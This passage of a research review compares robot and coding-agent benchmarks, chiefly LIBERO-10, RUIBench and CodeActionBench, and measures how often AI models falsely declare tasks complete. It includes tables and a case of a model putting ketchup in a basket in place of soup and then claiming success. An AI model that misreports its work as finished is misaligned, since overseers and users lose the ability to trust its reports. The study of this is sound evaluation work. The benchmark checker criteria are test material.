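The number of false claims hardly changed, although the percentages in the last column fell. With automatic retries, there was one more false claim than with no check, because four more episodes failed. All these differences are small enough to be due to chance, so the experiment gives no sign that the checks improved success and only weak evidence about honesty in reporting.

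Only 2 of 32 retries recovered a failed grasp, probably because whatever caused the first miss was still there on the second attempt. The test result therefore reflects poor recovery as much as the action-level checks. The checks might help more on a robot that could change its approach after a detected miss.

Bai and colleagues conclude that feedback on actions can't replace a check of the whole task, but they didn't try such a check during an episode.

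Even an agent that handles the right objects correctly can undo its own work. *LIBERO-Agent* (Diao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined five long simulated tasks stage by stage. GPT-6 Astra reached 39 stages in three runs of each task and failed 17 of them. In 9 of the 17, an action from one stage had disturbed or blocked another, for example by putting an object where it obstructed a later step. Only 4 were failures of the physical operation itself. For Claude Opus 5, 18 of 22 failures were in the physical operation and none came from interference between stages.

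If this pattern holds more widely, action-level checks will catch a smaller share of failures as agents get better at individual actions. A check made just after a successful placement can't detect that the robot will knock the object over two steps later.

A task-level check may also need more than a final photograph. *RobotWorld* (2026), a benchmark of 84 simulated tasks, gives several examples of what its hidden checkers require:

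- A mug near the centre of a table counts as placed only if it touches the table and the gripper has let go.
- A flying robot's payload has to stay within all its stability limits for at least the last two seconds.
- A repeated piano note counts only if the key came up between presses.
- A car parked in the right spot still fails if it had to reverse in and drove in forwards.

The last three depend on what happened before the final moment. A robot could record this itself with video, force readings or an event log, but a judge that receives one picture from each camera would have to guess. This is why RUIBench's judge couldn't assess whether a tune had been played.

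### Six frontier models on LIBERO-10

*From Reasoning to Action* (Espinola, Zhang and Xiang, October 2026) tested frontier models on LIBERO-10, the ten longest tasks in the LIBERO set. The models had no ready-made skills or object detector. At each turn, a model received two camera images and the robot's readings, then either gave the gripper a target position and orientation, declared the task done, or gave up.

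The prompt asked for visual evidence throughout. After closing the gripper, the model had to lift the object 3 to 5 centimetres and confirm in both camera views that it had risen. The model was told to declare success only when "the latest observation clearly shows" the requested final state.

Six models ran at three levels of reasoning effort, with 100 episodes each. The best result for each model was 44% for GPT-6 Astra, 43% for Gemini-4 Argon, 33% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, 12% for Claude Opus 5 and zero for GPT-6 Luna. Across all 1,800 episodes there were 1,400 failures, which ended as follows:

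| How the failed episode ended | Episodes | Share of failures |
|---|---|---|
| The model gave up | 681 | 48.6% |
| The model claimed success | 287 | 20.5% |
| The robot reached the limit of 900 control steps | 195 | 13.9% |
| A limit on calls or spending, or a technical error, cut it off | 237 | 16.9% |

In one example of a false claim, Claude Opus 5.5 had to put alphabet soup and tomato sauce in a basket. It put in the tomato sauce and a bottle of ketchup, then declared the task done with the soup still on the table. Checks on each grasp and placement would have passed, because the robot had successfully moved both the sauce and the ketchup.

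The models gave up more than twice as often as they falsely claimed success. The study didn't test a weaker prompt, so it can't show whether the prompt caused this difference. Requiring explicit evidence in CaP-X didn't raise success, and removing two warnings from VIGIL's prompt changed its scores only slightly.

### Why the rates can't be compared directly

The LIBERO-10 figure of 20.5% is not directly comparable with RUIBench's much worse 82.1% and 70.9%, because the studies gave agents different opportunities to be right or wrong. The biggest difference is that a hidden checker read LIBERO's exact state after every control step and ended the episode as soon as the goal conditions held. The models never received the checker's result, but they also never had to recognise a success. They could say "done" only while the task was unfinished, so every such claim was false by design.

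There were therefore no true claims to compare with the 287 false ones, so this study can't be used to calculate how far to trust a model's "done". The checker also protected finished work. In RUIBench, an agent that reaches the goal and keeps going can spoil the result, whereas in LIBERO-10 reaching the goal already counts as success.

Limits on steps, calls and spending ended another 432 of the failed episodes before the model gave any verdict. Of the 968 failed episodes that a model ended itself, 30% ended with a false claim of success. The total also combines models of very different ability, and Espinola and colleagues don't break down the false claims by model. GPT-6 Luna at its lowest setting used fewer than nine calls per episode and never succeeded, yet it counts as much in the total as GPT-6 Astra.

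A closer comparison comes from Lyu and colleagues, whose CodeActionBench also hid the verdict and let agents decide when to stop. It tested GPT-6 Astra in Codex, the same pairing as in RUIBench:

| | RUIBench, Claude Code | RUIBench, Codex | CodeActionBench, Codex | LIBERO-10, all models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Episodes | 390 | 390 | 75 | 1,800 |
| Success rate | 70% | 72% | 73% | 22% |
| Failures claimed as successes | 96 of 117 | 78 of 110 | 3 of 20 | 287 of 1,400 |
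| False claims per 100 episodes | 24.6 | 20.0 | 4.0 | 15.9 |
| Claims of success that were true | 74% | 78% | 95% | Not measurable |

Codex succeeded about equally often in the two benchmarks but made five times as many false claims per episode in RUIBench. The difference is too large to be chance, even with only 20 failures in CodeActionBench, so a model's false-claim rate is evidently not fixed.

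One possible reason is how an episode ends. In CodeActionBench, the closing command has a field for the agent to state whether it succeeded, so it can stop and report failure in the same call. RUIBench has separate commands for finishing and giving up. An agent that has done all it can may choose "done" to mean it has stopped working, even if it has noticed a fallen domino. The tasks and robots also differ, and neither study compared the two kinds of ending.

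Limits can also make a model's judgement look better than it is. When Claude Opus 5 ran in Claude Code on CodeActionBench, it claimed success in 11 of 41 failures (27%). But a limit ended 18 of the other failed runs before the model made any claim. It gave a verdict in the remaining 23, so nearly half of its verdicts on failed runs were wrong.

### Moves that stop short

The LIBERO-10 study also compared the gripper positions the models commanded with the gripper's actual position at the next observation. The gripper covered 64% to 72% of the commanded distance on average, depending on the model, and between 21% and 36% of moves covered less than half. If a model commanded a 10-centimetre move and treated it as complete, the gripper's assumed position would typically be about 3 centimetres off, enough to miss a can.

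The message returned after each move gave the number of steps the controller had run but not whether the gripper had arrived, so a completed command was poor evidence that the gripper had reached its target. But the robot's readings included the gripper's actual position at every turn, so a model could calculate any shortfall by subtracting that position from the target, without interpreting an image or consulting an oracle.

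When a model ended an episode, it had to write down what would have been useful to know at the start. Moves that fell short came up in 91% of Claude Opus 5's notes on failed episodes, 42% of GPT-6 Astra's and 16% of Gemini-4 Argon's. After one failure, GPT-6.1 Sol wrote "check actual pose rather than requested pose". The researchers logged these notes but never gave them to the models in later episodes.
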